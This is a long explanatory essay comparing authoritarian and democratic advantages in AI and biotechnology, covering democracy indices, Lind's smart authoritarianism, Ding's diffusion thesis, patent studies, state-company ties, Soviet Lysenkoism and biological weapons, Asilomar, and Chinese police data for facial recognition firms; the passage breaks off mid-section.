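# Authoritarian and democratic advantages in AI and biotechnology, and the relationship between states and private firms

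## What is claimed about each political system, and how states and companies are tied together

Political scientists and economists have long debated whether authoritarian or democratic government is better for technological progress. The debate now centres on artificial intelligence (AI) and biotechnology, which uses living cells and organisms to make drugs, vaccines and other products. Both fields matter to a country's wealth and armed forces, and China, a one-party state, competes with the United States in both. Private companies build most of the leading AI systems and develop many of the new drugs, so a government's power increasingly depends on firms it does not own. Citizens who want to hold someone accountable for a decision may find that it was made by a company rather than by anyone they elected.

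### Degrees of democracy

Voters in an authoritarian state cannot remove their rulers through free elections, and no independent court can bind those rulers. A democratic state has competitive elections, independent courts and a press that is free to criticise the government. Most countries lie between the two. The V-Dem Institute at the University of Gothenburg scores each country from 0 to 1 on its Liberal Democracy Index. One part of the index measures the quality of elections and the freedoms around them, and the other measures the checks that courts, legislature and law place on the executive. Using the same data, *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) counted 92 autocracies and 87 democracies at the end of 2025, though 21 countries were so close to the dividing line that they might belong on the other side.

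The two parts of the index can come apart, as the 2025 scores of six countries show.

| Country | Overall index | Elections | Courts and other checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| United States | 0.57 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Singapore | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.77 |
| United Arab Emirates | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.26 |
| Russia | 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| China | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.14 |

Several arguments for democracy are really arguments for good courts and secure property, which a country can have without competitive elections. Singapore, for example, scores about as high as the United States on courts and checks on government but far lower on elections.

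In 2025 the United States dropped out of V-Dem's top category, liberal democracy, for the first time in over 50 years. Nord and colleagues say the worst part of the decline is weaker legislative checks on the president, and they rate American elections as stable for now. Freedom House, a Washington research group with its own 100-point scale, gave Russia 12 and China 9 for 2025. It still classes the United States as free, at 81 points, the country's lowest score in a series that starts with 1972, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US earns its lowest-ever score on freedom index*. V-Dem and Freedom House classify the United States differently, but both rate it far above China.

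### Four outcomes that the debate merges

Claims that one system is "ahead" tend to conflate four things, and a country can do well on one and badly on another. Invention is the first appearance of a technique or product anywhere in the world. Speed of building is how quickly a country turns known techniques into working factories, data centres, medicines or models. Spread, which economists call diffusion, is how widely firms and people across the economy adopt the technology. Direction is the choice of what engineers work on and for whose benefit.

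Treating invention and building as the same thing confuses the dispute over China. Sceptics point out that neither mRNA vaccines nor AI chatbots originated in China, which is a point about invention. Jennifer Lind, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, argues in her book *Autocracy 2.0* (2025) that autocracies can innovate. In *The Perfect Dictatorship?*, a critical review of the book, Bequelin (2026) recounts her reply to the sceptics that innovation also includes cheaper production and new uses for existing products, and that China has excelled at these. Both sides can be right, since Lind is largely talking about building.

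Figures on AI use do not show a clear advantage for either democratic or authoritarian states. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) estimates that 70.1 per cent of working-age people in the United Arab Emirates used AI in the first quarter of 2026, against 31.3 per cent in the United States, which ranked 21st. Earlier figures in Campus Technology's *AI Adoption Is Surging, but Infrastructure and Language Gaps Persist* (2026), which include China, also put the Emirates first, at 59.4 per cent, followed by Singapore (58.6), Norway (45.3) and Ireland (41.7), with the United States at 26.3 and China at 15.4. All four leaders are small and rich, and two are firmly democratic. The estimates rest partly on data from Windows computers, with a correction for other devices, so they are probably less reliable for countries where people mostly use AI on phones.

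The direction of technological development can't be measured on such a scale, because whether a country is better off with more facial recognition or more cancer research depends on what one wants from technology. Researchers can at most show who chose the direction and what they chose.

### The two arguments, step by step

The argument for an authoritarian advantage starts with the claim that a government facing no real election and no independent court can direct money, land, credit and engineers to one technology. Few bodies can veto its decisions, so construction starts sooner. It can also give companies data that a judge or privacy regulator elsewhere would withhold. Police camera footage, for instance, can act as a subsidy to makers of facial recognition. Because the ruling party expects to stay in power, it can follow a fifteen-year plan. Firms therefore build faster and on a larger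 scale. Yoon, Boudreaux and Kim (2024), in *Connecting the dots between democracy and innovation*, trace the core of this reasoning to work from the 1970s, which held that autocratic governments are decisive and solve coordination problems more efficiently.

This process can fail at the first step, gathering resources, because rulers need supporters and supporters expect payment. Chatham House's *China's 'smart authoritarianism' has upended ideas about autocracies' limitations* (2025), a comment by Lind, describes autocrats who hand out lucrative government jobs and officials who plunder the budgets for education and research. The process can also fail when the ruler chooses a target, since the lack of a veto helps only if the target is a good one. Subordinates who fear the leader filter their reports, so a bad choice can continue for years. Long-term plans are fragile too, because nobody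 can hold the ruler to them. From 2020 the Chinese government cracked down on its own technology companies, and Lind concedes in *How China achieved innovation without freedom* (2025) that it destroyed a huge amount of national wealth before easing off from 2023. Even if every step succeeds, the result is faster building and firmer control of direction, with no particular reason to expect more invention.

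The case for democracy is that it should lead to more invention and fewer expensive mistakes, for four reasons. When information flows freely, researchers can find out what others know, criticise it and combine it with their own ideas. Censorship makes this knowledge harder to find, and fear of informers makes people less willing to share it. When property is secure, inventors risk their money because they expect to keep the returns. A free press, an opposition and courts expose failing projects and force the government to change course. Able people from abroad move to places where they can work and speak as they like.

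Each part of the argument for democracies also has a weakness. Secure property rights may depend little on elections. Yoon and colleagues class Singapore among the most market-friendly countries in the world while noting its censorship. Correcting a mistake requires changing policy as well as exposing the problem, and a deadlocked or compliant legislature can leave a well-publicised mistake in place. Attracting talented researchers depends on their wanting to come and on the host country letting them in. Segal observes in *The AI Balance of Power* that the United States attracts the world's best AI researchers while China trains close to half of the top tier. This favours the United States only as long as the Chinese graduates leave, and most of the engineers at DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI company, trained in China.

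### The king's dilemma and Lind's answer

The pessimistic view of autocracy takes its name from the political scientist Samuel Huntington's "king's dilemma". Tight control stifles innovation and growth, but loosening it lets in forces that may topple the regime. Lind cites Mikhail Gorbachev, who loosened control of the Soviet Union and lost it, as an example of the danger. In an interview with The Wire China, she described how other scholars explain the dilemma. To stay in power, the regime gives private goods, such as jobs and contracts, to the small group whose support it needs. It therefore neglects public goods, such as schools and research, and innovation suffers.

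Lind accepts that the trade-off exists but denies that it leaves only two options. *Unpacking the Rise of 'Smart Authoritarianism' in China* (Hendrix, 2026) summarizes her "smart authoritarianism" as a strategy that seeks to keep political dominance while limiting the economic damage from repression. China's leaders invested in universities and let students, scientists and business people travel. They kept the economy stable enough to reassure foreign investors, whose factories brought technology with them. They tolerated private firms and private media under party supervision. Censors learned to slow access to unwelcome material or bury it under other material, which attracted less notice than a crude ban would have. Police relied less on open violence and more on surveillance and early, selective coercion. By 2025 China ranked tenth in the Global Innovation Index, ahead of Japan, Germany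 and France.

Lind writes that smart authoritarians can innovate, but she expressly does not claim that they innovate better than democracies. Her claim is narrower than the debate around it suggests. On her account, the strategy is meant to balance growth against the regime's survival, so some lost growth is by design.

Bequelin doubts that "low-intensity repression" is the right phrase for a state whose conduct in Xinjiang, according to the United Nations, may have amounted to crimes against humanity. He also argues that the Chinese formula requires a government to read its society's mood accurately and quickly enough to know where it can safely relax. If he is right that most autocracies lack the means to do this, not every dictator could copy it.

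Lind's model is also hard to test. She says it allows for periods of tightening and of loosening, so neither the crackdown of 2020 nor the relief of 2023 can count against it. A real test would require a long period of tightening. If Chinese invention held up, Huntington's dilemma would look weaker than almost everyone has assumed. If invention fell and the party still did not relent, it would no longer be practising smart authoritarianism. According to Bequelin, Lind herself acknowledges that the growing emphasis on security under Xi Jinping has begun to produce the familiar symptoms.

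### Ding on spread

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, thinks much of this debate concerns the wrong outcome. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that the country that spreads a general-purpose technology most widely gains the most from it, whoever invented it. These technologies, such as electricity, have so many uses that they change most of the economy. Germany had the star chemists of the late nineteenth century, but the United States pulled ahead by spreading machine tools and basic chemical processes across many industries. Japan dominated consumer electronics in the 1980s, but American firms then used computers across far more of their economy. Ding attributes the wider spread in both cases to "skill infrastructure", the education and training that produce a broad base of competent engineers as well as a few brilliant ones.

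*The diffusion deficit in scientific and technological power* (Ding, 2024) applies this argument to China and argues that assessments of its rise rely too heavily on its capacity to produce novel advances. Ding's book concludes that the United States is better placed to spread AI. The United States also ranks ahead of China in the survey figures above, but these are an imperfect test because a person who asks a chatbot for a recipe counts as a user without adding to productivity.

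Ding's book leaves open whether any of this favours democracy. In *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a set of reviews with Ding's response, Drezner called the argument "devoid of politics", and Wei and Solingen asked whether regime type affects what a country does with technology that has spread successfully. Ding answered tentatively that decentralised systems of science and technology might respond faster when the demand for skills shifts. He added that they might also be better at policies that benefit many scattered users, rather than the small, well-organised group that gains from support for a single leading industry. This is suggestive, but decentralised does not mean democratic, since an autocracy can leave a good deal to its provinces and a democracy can run its universities from the capital.

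Kang, another reviewer, suggested more simply that Japan failed to overtake the United States because it had too few people. Ding replied that in the early 1990s Japan reached about 85 per cent of American output per head and 71 per cent of total American output, whereas China's total output is now around 65 per cent of America's. Japan's smaller population therefore did not by itself rule out overtaking the United States.

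### What the cross-national studies found

If a country's political system affects discovery, the effect should show up across many countries. The philosopher Karl Popper held that open criticism and the free exchange of ideas promote discovery, and economists have tested this "Popper hypothesis" using patent records.

*Does democracy cause innovation?* (Gao, Zang and colleagues, 2017) used data on 156 countries from 1964 to 2010. Democracies produce more innovation than autocracies, but they also differ in many other ways, so the study used difference-in-differences, a method that compared the change in patenting in countries that became democratic with the change over the same years in countries that did not. Democracy had no direct positive effect on the number of patents, on how often later patents cited them, or on their originality.

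In *The impacts of democracy on innovation*, Wang, Feng and colleagues counted patent and trademark applications in 132 countries from 1980 to 2017. They used a statistical technique (panel GMM) that draws on past values of the variables to reduce the risk of mistaking effect for cause. Yoon and colleagues, who set out to explain why studies on this subject disagree, report that Wang, Feng and colleagues found a positive relationship between democracy and innovation.

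Yoon and colleagues tested whether democracy affects innovation indirectly, through market-friendly institutions and freedom of information. They studied 121 countries from 2000 to 2010, measuring innovation by patents granted in the United States, freedom of information by an index of press freedom, and democracy on a scale from −10 to 10. Each extra point of democracy was associated with 0.93 more points of press freedom, and each point of press freedom with roughly half a per cent more patents. A 12-point rise in democracy, about the distance from autocracy to democracy, therefore corresponds to a 5.9 per cent gain in patents through press freedom. The market channel added about one per cent and was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

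That gain is modest. When Yoon and colleagues separated the two channels in the same paper, the remaining direct link between democracy and patents was negative, and larger than the indirect gain. The overall estimate was −0.029 per point, which would mean about 30 per cent fewer patents over 12 points, though the estimate was not statistically significant by the usual standard. The safest reading is that freer information helps somewhat, but that becoming a democracy does not by itself raise patenting in the years soon afterwards.

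None of these studies settles the argument about China. Patents measure invention, but they are weak evidence of how fast a country builds technology, how widely the technology spreads or what direction it takes. Commander, Estrin and De Silva (2022), in *Political systems affect innovation*, associate democracy with more innovation overall, but they also find that different systems produce different forms of innovation, which a single count would hide. Methods that compare changes in political system rely mainly on data from countries that changed. China and the United States dominate the debate but contribute very little to these estimates, because neither switched system in the years covered.

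### Why two countries are not enough

China and the United States differ in far more than politics, so a direct comparison of the two cannot replace statistical evidence. China has about four times the population and a much larger home market as a result. It industrialised when globalisation rewarded low-cost exporters, and it could draw on a wealthy and enterprising diaspora. By Segal's figures, the United States held about 75 per cent of the world's computing capacity in clusters of AI chips in May 2025, and China about 15 per cent. Chips could explain any American lead in AI models, and the size of the home market could explain any Chinese advantage in the price of batteries. With two cases and at least five differences, no result could show which difference was responsible. The writer Dan Wang's contrast between a China of engineers and an America of lawyers has the same problem.

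Bequelin also notes that Hong Kong, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan modernised in much the same way as China, some under democracy, some under autocracy and some in between. Comparisons like this are more useful because the political systems differ while other conditions are roughly similar. Evidence from a single country before and after its government changed its conduct is also more useful.

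### How states and companies are tied together

A country is not a single actor, though the claims above treat it as one. In 2024 private investment in AI in the United States exceeded $109 billion, while the federal government put roughly $3.3 billion into non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year. Segal contrasts this with nuclear physics, space exploration and the internet, where public money drove the discoveries. State capability, meaning what a government can get done, now includes much that it can do only through companies. This makes it harder to identify who is accountable, meaning which holders of power must explain their decisions to someone who can correct or punish them. Five kinds of tie between states and companies recur, and a single company may have all five at once.

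| The state as | Who depends on whom | Who answers, and to whom |
|---|---|---|
| Funder | The company on the state, if public money is a large part of its budget | The official who awards the money, to a legislature and auditors, or to party superiors |
| Customer | The company on the sales; the state on the supplier, if no substitute exists | The agency, for what it buys; the company, for what the contract requires |
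| Regulator | The company on permission; the state on the company's technical knowledge | The company, to the regulator; the regulator, to courts and legislature where these are independent |
| Part-owner | The company on the state's vote or veto; the state on the value of its stake | Unclear, since the state supervises a firm from which it profits |
| Commander | The company on the state's restraint; the state on the company's staff to carry out the order | Whoever gave the order, if the order is public and a court can review it |

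Funding gives a government little leverage over a company that can raise far more from investors, as the largest American AI developers now can. A government that buys a company's products can even come to depend on the company. Segal describes the dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, over surveillance and autonomous weapons in late 2025 and early 2026. The Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply chain risk while Claude was supporting American military operations in Iran. Weaker states are more exposed, because a foreign company could cut off their access to models or computing capacity in a dispute over tax or regulation.

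Regulators also depend on the leading developers for information. The developers understand their systems better than the officials who supervise them, so a regulator may learn of a dangerous capability only when the company reports it. Part-ownership offers a way around this because it gives the state a role inside the firm. A "golden share", a small state shareholding that carries special rights such as a board seat or a veto, can give a government far more influence than the size of its investment would suggest. It also leaves outsiders unable to tell whether management or the government made a given decision.

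Authoritarian and democratic governments can both give orders to private companies. China's policy of military-civil fusion speeds the transfer of dual-use technologies, those with both civilian and military uses, to its armed forces, and American governments have legal powers to compel or forbid company actions. Where courts are independent and the press is free, a company can refuse an order, publish it and ask a judge to strike it down. Without those protections, its main recourse is to bargain in private, and the public may never learn of the order.

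## Soviet biology: political control of a science and a hidden weapons programme

The Soviet state owned the country's farms, factories and laboratories, so its leaders could direct biologists without bargaining with private companies. In the 1930s and 1940s they used that power to wreck Soviet genetics. From the 1970s they used it to secretly build the largest known biological weapons programme, in breach of a treaty.

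### How Lysenko won

In the 1920s, the Soviet government funded genetics and encouraged geneticists to work with foreigners, according to *Lysenkoism Against Genetics* (Borinskaya, Ermolaev and Kolchinsky, 2019). The field's best-known figure, Nikolai Vavilov, collected seeds in about 50 countries and set up breeding stations across the Soviet Union. More than 2,000 people came to a congress of geneticists and breeders in Leningrad in January 1929.

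Joseph Stalin forced the peasants into collective farms, which led to hunger, and officials wanted quick remedies. Trofim Lysenko, a young agronomist from a Ukrainian peasant family, offered vernalization, which meant chilling the seeds of winter crops so that farmers could sow them in spring. He said yields would rise greatly and the plants would pass the change on to their descendants. Geneticists already knew the second claim was false, and earlier researchers in Russia, Germany and the United States had found no gain in yield. In 1929 several Soviet specialists called the method promising but asked for thorough trials first. The government ordered farms to start using it in 1931 anyway. Geneticists said they needed four or five years to breed a new crop variety, but Lysenko promised to do it in two or three.

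By 1935 vernalization had proved too laborious, and it sometimes reduced the number of seeds that germinated. Lysenko blamed enemies, an explanation that appealed to Stalin as he began his terror. In 1937 Lysenko complained that the leaders of the Lenin All-Union Academy of Agricultural Sciences were not supporting his work. Soon afterwards the state shot the academy's president and two of his deputies, and in 1938 Lysenko became president. Between 1936 and 1938 the state executed 12 of the academy's 52 full members on false charges. Lysenko and his chief ideologist, Isai Prezent, denounced Vavilov to the prime minister in 1939. Police arrested Vavilov the next year, and he starved to death in prison in 1943.

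Even so, universities went on teaching genetics and biologists went on criticising Lysenko until 1948.

### The session of August 1948

In October 1947 Lysenko wrote to Stalin asking for administrative measures against the geneticists. Stalin agreed. He too believed that organisms inherit traits their parents acquired during life, and he needed someone to blame for a post-war famine that had killed about two million people. Lysenko was also promising him a new wheat that would yield 15,000 kilograms per hectare, when ordinary wheat yielded 700 to 800.

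About 700 people attended the session of the agricultural academy that opened in Moscow on 31 July 1948. Stalin had gone over Lysenko's main speech beforehand. Of the 56 speakers, eight defended genetics or the freedom to discuss it. In his closing remarks, printed as *Lysenko on the Situation in Biological Science* (1948), Lysenko announced that the party's Central Committee "has examined my report and approved it". From then on, disagreeing with him about heredity also meant disagreeing with the party. Three of the eight recanted at once and four did so later. The eighth, Joseph Rapoport, refused. The party expelled him, and he could not return to science for ten years.

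The purge of institutions took weeks. On 26 August, the leaders of the USSR Academy of Sciences issued *Michurinist Biology* (1948), a decree named after a plant breeder whose reputation Lysenko had used. They removed the head of their biology division and an institute director, closed three laboratories, and ordered geneticists removed from scientific councils and the editorial boards of journals. In a second resolution that day, *Party Control of Science-Genetics* (1948), they confessed to having supported "pseudo-science". The minister of higher education ordered the dismissal of everyone who had actively opposed Lysenko's doctrine, and officials destroyed textbooks and laboratory strains. Borinskaya and colleagues quote a later official inquiry that counted 127 teachers dismissed that autumn, 66 of them professors. The inquiry put the total number of people dismissed, demoted or removed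 from leading posts at several thousand.

### Why no institution corrected the error

Poor harvests should have refuted Lysenko's claims about crops, but that required someone to connect the harvests to his method and have the power to change policy.

The agriculture officials could have done so first, but they had ordered mass use of the method before the trials that specialists wanted, and much of what they heard about results came from Lysenko. When the method visibly failed, he spoke of sabotage and so turned the failure into a charge against his critics. Some members of the agricultural academy were competent to judge him, but after the executions he ran the academy.

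In April 1948 Yuri Zhdanov, head of the Central Committee's science section, told party officials that Lysenko was suppressing other approaches, according to Seventeen Moments in Soviet History's *Triumph of T. D. Lysenko*. Lysenko complained to Stalin and offered to resign, and Zhdanov had to write a letter of repentance. Biologists and plant breeders had been sending complaints to the Central Committee since the end of the war. All these appeals ended up with Stalin, who had already made up his mind. Foreign geneticists also protested, but in the early Cold War their support made their Soviet colleagues look disloyal.

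After the purge, Lysenko's allies controlled the university departments and journals, so students who might have become critics learned his doctrine instead. A dismissed professor could not appeal to an independent court, and voters could not remove the government that dismissed him.

The recovery of Soviet genetics depended on a change of ruler and on scientists whom the state needed for its weapons. Stalin died in 1953. His successor, Nikita Khrushchev, believed Lysenko's new promises but relaxed censorship and repression. In 1955 more than 300 scientists, including heads of the nuclear and space programmes, signed a letter demanding an end to Lysenko's dominance. Lysenko lost the presidency of the agricultural academy, and in 1956 and 1957 physics institutes began to house genetics laboratories. Seventeen Moments in Soviet History dates the end of the halt in genetic research to the mid-1960s,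 which is true of most of the country but not of these laboratories. Genetics returned to the general curriculum only after the party removed Khrushchev in October 1964. A tacit ban on criticising Lysenko lasted another twenty years.

### Biopreparat

By the early 1970s the Soviet leadership wanted to use modern genetics for weapons. President Richard Nixon had ended the American offensive programme in November 1969. At about the same time, according to *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016), the Soviet government decided to do essentially the opposite. Milton Leitenberg, who wrote a history of the programme with Zilinskas, testified to the U.S. House of Representatives that the Central Committee approved a massive expansion at the end of 1971 (*The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, 2014). On 10 April 1972 the Soviet Union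 signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which forbids countries to develop, produce or stockpile such weapons. A British draft had provided for on-site inspection, but Soviet and American negotiators removed that provision.

Biopreparat, founded in 1974 and officially a civilian pharmaceutical organisation, was one of several covers for the Soviet biological weapons programme. Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* lists five military laboratories and nearly 50 other institutes and factories, which operated under the names of Biopreparat, the agriculture and health ministries, and the Academy of Sciences. The academy had condemned genetics in 1948 but now helped to hide weapons research based on it. The programme's capabilities far exceeded those of any other known programme, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Preventing Proliferation of Biological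 Weapons* (2002).

The Soviet weapons programme is strong evidence that an authoritarian government can concentrate people and money on a goal for two decades. But the goal may have rested on a mistake. Leitenberg and Zilinskas, quoted in Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012), argue that Soviet officials expanded at least one part of the programme because they wrongly believed that the United States was still making the same weapon. Very few people knew enough to question that belief. It is also hard to see what the Soviet Union gained from the weapons, since it denied having them and so could not use them to deter an enemy.

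### The Sverdlovsk outbreak

In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a laboratory in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, after maintenance staff failed to replace a filter. The laboratory belonged to the armed forces rather than to Biopreparat. Soldiers did not tell even the local health authorities about the leak, and Scientific American's *Time to Worry about Anthrax Again* suggests that doctors could have saved more people had they known.

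Nobody knows exactly how many people died. The official Soviet count was 66 deaths among 96 cases. *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001) puts the toll at 68 or more. Witnesses spoke of about 105 deaths, and early press reports gave a figure of a thousand. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* attributes the remaining doubt to the KGB, the Soviet security service, which reportedly destroyed most of the hospital records.

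The Soviet government said that people had eaten tainted meat. American intelligence agencies rejected this in 1980, but independent scientists found the story credible for years. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist and campaigner against biological weapons, examined the evidence at the CIA's request and doubted the agency's conclusion. He arranged for Soviet scientists to present their account in the United States in 1988, and told a Senate hearing in 1989 that the evidence supported it. He had good reason to be wary of the intelligence agencies. The American government had accused Soviet allies of using a toxin called "yellow rain" in Southeast Asia, and investigations in which Meselson took part found that charge unsubstantiated.

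The deception continued under Mikhail Gorbachev's policy of openness. In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain. *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) uses Kremlin papers to trace what officials did next. In January 1990 the foreign ministry proposed telling the West that Sverdlovsk was under investigation. The defence minister objected, and a day later Viktor Karpov, a deputy foreign minister, withdrew the wording. When Britain and the United States protested in May, the Politburo member in charge of military industry sent Gorbachev a misleadingly selective account of the programme. Karpov told the Biopreparat official who brought him the reply to the protest that "none of what is written here is true", according to a presentation by CISSM (2013), a security research centre at the University of Maryland.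 In August the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, still assured his American counterpart that the Soviet Union had no biological weapons.

After the Soviet Union collapsed, the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted that a weapons laboratory had caused the outbreak. He told President George Bush in February 1992 and said so publicly in an interview in May, which the Los Angeles Times reported in *Soviet Germ Lab Caused Epidemic in '79* (1992). Yeltsin, who had been the party chief in Sverdlovsk in 1979, said that the KGB had privately conceded the military's responsibility. He said he had complained to the head of the KGB, who had the laboratories ordered shut, but that the military moved them to another region. If his account is true, even a senior party official could not find out whether the army had obeyed.

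Meselson took a team to the city in 1992 and 1993. Their paper, *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979* (1994), showed that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory, which confirmed the explanation he had doubted. Yeltsin promised pensions to the bereaved families, but according to Wampler and Blanton, the survivors had apparently not received them by 2001. In 1998, a Russian general again denied the accident.

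### American biology in the same years

The United States also funded its leading biology with public money, much of it from the National Institutes of Health (NIH). The scientists who did this research warned of its dangers themselves. In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, described a plan to put genes from a tumour virus into a common gut bacterium. Her course instructor objected that the bacteria might spread cancer, and she dropped the experiment. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) describes what followed. In July 1974 Berg and others published a letter asking colleagues to pause two kinds of gene-splicing experiment. In February 1975 scientists met at Asilomar in California to agree on precautions, and in 1976 the NIH held a public hearing and issued guidelines that broadly followed the experts' recommendations.

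Asilomar was less open than its reputation suggests. The planners considered inviting Ethan Signer, a biologist who wanted to discuss eugenics and the question of who should control research, but did not. David Baltimore, one of the organisers, opened the meeting by excluding human genetic engineering and biological warfare from the discussion. One working group had drafted a call for a treaty against altering microbes for military purposes. *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas* (Cobb, 2025) describes how Berg and Baltimore kept it out of the final statement. The Soviet Union had already begun a programme to develop such microbes. The meeting also ignored a plea for support from Alexander Goldfarb, a molecular biologist who was trying to leave the Soviet Union.

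Few of those present knew that Stanford had applied for a patent on the basic gene-splicing technique in November 1974. The named inventors, Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, had signed the letter asking for a pause. John Morrow, who had worked with them, asked how anyone could patent research that the NIH had mainly funded, and he refused to sign away his claim as an inventor. In April 1976 Boyer and the venture capitalist Robert Swanson founded Genentech to make drugs with the technique.

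Commercial rivalry soon strained the safety rules. In early 1977 a researcher at the University of California, San Francisco, who was racing to clone the insulin gene, used a piece of carrier DNA that the NIH had not yet certified. Yi reports that the laboratory kept working with the results after it discovered the breach, and only later destroyed them. Rumours, a reporter's questions and a university inquiry exposed the affair that same year, whereas the truth about Sverdlovsk took thirteen years to emerge. The guidelines' larger weakness was that they did not bind privately funded research.

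Until 1980 the federal government normally kept the rights to inventions it had paid for. Industry had licensed fewer than 4 per cent of about 28,000 federal patents, according to the Robert and Elizabeth Dole Archive's *Problem to Policy*. The Bayh-Dole Act of 12 December 1980 let universities own such inventions and license them to companies. The archive credits the Act with revolutionising biotechnology, but the industry already existed. Genentech was four years old and had sold shares to the public, and Feldman and Clayton date Stanford's patent to ten days before the Act. The Act probably helped later companies more. The Congressional Research Service's *The Bayh-Dole Act* reports general agreement that the law has met its objectives, though some experts want Congress to reconsider its patent rules. Morrow's complaint that the public had paid for something a few institutions would own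 applies to the Act as a whole.

### Political control or economic planning?

Central planning made Lysenko more dangerous. Collectivisation caused the food crisis that gave him his opportunity, and a single order in 1931 could spread an untested method across the country. In a market, farmers could have tried the method on one field and dropped it if it failed.

Central planning does not explain why the state banned genetics. Vavilov had built his network of breeding stations with state money, and American molecular biologists depended on state funding too. Soviet physics had the same planners and the same party as biology. Ideologists prepared a session to condemn quantum physics and relativity, and Borinskaya and colleagues say that only the military importance of nuclear research stopped it. East Germany also had a one-party government and a planned economy, yet Lysenko's biology found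 almost no support there. Hungarian scientists were openly criticising it by 1953, eleven years before Lysenko lost his protector in Moscow.

The scientific error also occurred outside dictatorships. Some Japanese biologists took Lysenko seriously until the mid-1950s, and a few kept publishing in his support for decades, but they could not dismiss colleagues who disagreed. Soviet biology was damaged because the ruler could settle a scientific question by decree and punish anyone who reopened it. Khrushchev also supported Lysenko after 1953, so it is hard to attribute the whole affair to Stalin's personality.

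Planning and political control worked together in Biopreparat and produced a great deal of capacity. But the key technique came from California, so the programme is better evidence of an ability to build than to invent. It also complicates the king's dilemma between control and innovation, because Soviet leaders kept tight control while giving selected biologists the modern genetics they needed. China's present drug industry suggests that a one-party state can extend that freedom much further. In the Soviet Union, it depended on how much the leadership valued a field. In 1948, physicists could point to the bomb, but geneticists could offer only better crops in four or five years, which was slower than Lysenko had promised.

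## Facial recognition in China: police contracts and data as help to companies

Unlike the Soviet state, which owned the laboratories it directed, Chinese police forces buy facial recognition software from private companies, which can sell related products to shops and banks. The economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman have studied whether this trade helps the companies as well as the police. Their work is some of the most direct evidence that an authoritarian government can speed up a branch of AI through repression itself.

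### What a company gets from the police

Facial recognition software learns to match faces from very large collections of images, preferably ones that show the same people from several angles. Police street cameras record such images. In August 2018, for example, a police department in Heilongjiang province hired a company to supply a system that could store and analyse at least 30 million facial images. The company earned revenue from the contract, and its engineers gained access to images that were not publicly available.

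A company can spend its revenue and its engineers' time only once, but it can reuse police footage. For example, its engineers can adapt software trained to follow a suspect from one camera to the next so that it follows a customer through a shop. Economists call this an economy of scope, meaning that using one input in two lines of business makes it cheaper to run both together.

People in the industry knew the footage was valuable. In 2019 the founder of a leading Chinese AI company said that "Government data are the biggest source of data for AI firms like us" (quoted in Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman, *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*, 2022). Li Keqiang, then China's premier, said that government agencies controlled 80 per cent of the country's data.

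### When data acts as a subsidy

A contract that comes with data can still hurt a company's commercial business, because the police work has to be done by someone. Beraja and colleagues set out the possibilities in a short model. A company's output of commercial software, q, depends on four things: government data (g), private data (p), resources that both lines of business can share, such as tools for managing large datasets (s), and resources that only one line can use at a time, such as engineers (n). If a contract brings more government data, commercial output changes by

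Δq/Δg = ∂q/∂g + (∂q/∂p)(Δp/Δg) + (∂q/∂s)(Δs/Δg) + (∂q/∂n)(Δn/Δg)

The direct benefit of the police data, ∂q/∂g, is positive. The term with p is negative if the company uses police data in place of private data. The term with s is positive if engineers get better at handling large datasets, and the term with n is negative if the police system takes them away from commercial products. The total is positive, and the data subsidises the commercial business, only when the direct benefit and the shared learning outweigh the loss of engineers and private data.

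Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2021), in an earlier version of *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*, extended the idea to a whole economy. In their model, inventors choose between government software, commercial software and goods that need no data. The state buys government software for surveillance, which produces data as a by-product. Companies can buy private data, but they can get government data only by winning a government contract. Under these assumptions, a state that spends more on surveillance, or shares more of its data, draws inventors towards software and can raise the economy's long-run growth rate.

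This holds only if commercial software can easily replace other goods. Otherwise new software would mostly lower the price of software, and inventors would lose interest in developing more.

Faster growth may still leave people worse off, because surveillance uses resources that could have gone into consumption, and people dislike being watched and having their data passed on. Beraja and colleagues conclude that a government may be justified in giving data to companies when economies of scope are strong and citizens' privacy concerns are limited. An authoritarian government can get the growth even when those concerns are strong, since citizens who object cannot vote it out or sue it.

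In *Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data*, Karpa, Klarl and Rochlitz (2021) call the Chinese practice an "input-subsidy" and attribute it partly to privacy rules much weaker than those in Europe or the United States. The subsidy also costs the state little, because the state collects the footage anyway.

### Police forces with many cameras and with few

To test whether the data matters, the economists had to separate its effect from those of the other things a contract brings, such as money, reputation and political connections. They started with nearly three million Chinese government contracts from 2013 to 2019 and a list of 7,837 companies that make facial recognition software. Local police and other security agencies had signed 28,023 contracts with these companies, and 1,095 of the companies had won at least one.

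The researchers measured innovation by counting the new software and major upgrades that Chinese companies must register with a ministry. A neural network trained on 13,000 hand-labelled examples sorted these products by intended customer. It was right only 72 per cent of the time in the median test, which is a real weakness in a study that depends on telling commercial products from government ones. However, the results held when the researchers counted only products that the network had classified with more confidence.

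Every company in Beraja and colleagues' main comparison won a police or security contract. They called a company's first contract data-rich if the prefecture that awarded it (an administrative area below the province) had more high-resolution cameras per head than the median, and data-scarce otherwise. They then compared how companies' output changed after data-rich and data-scarce first contracts.

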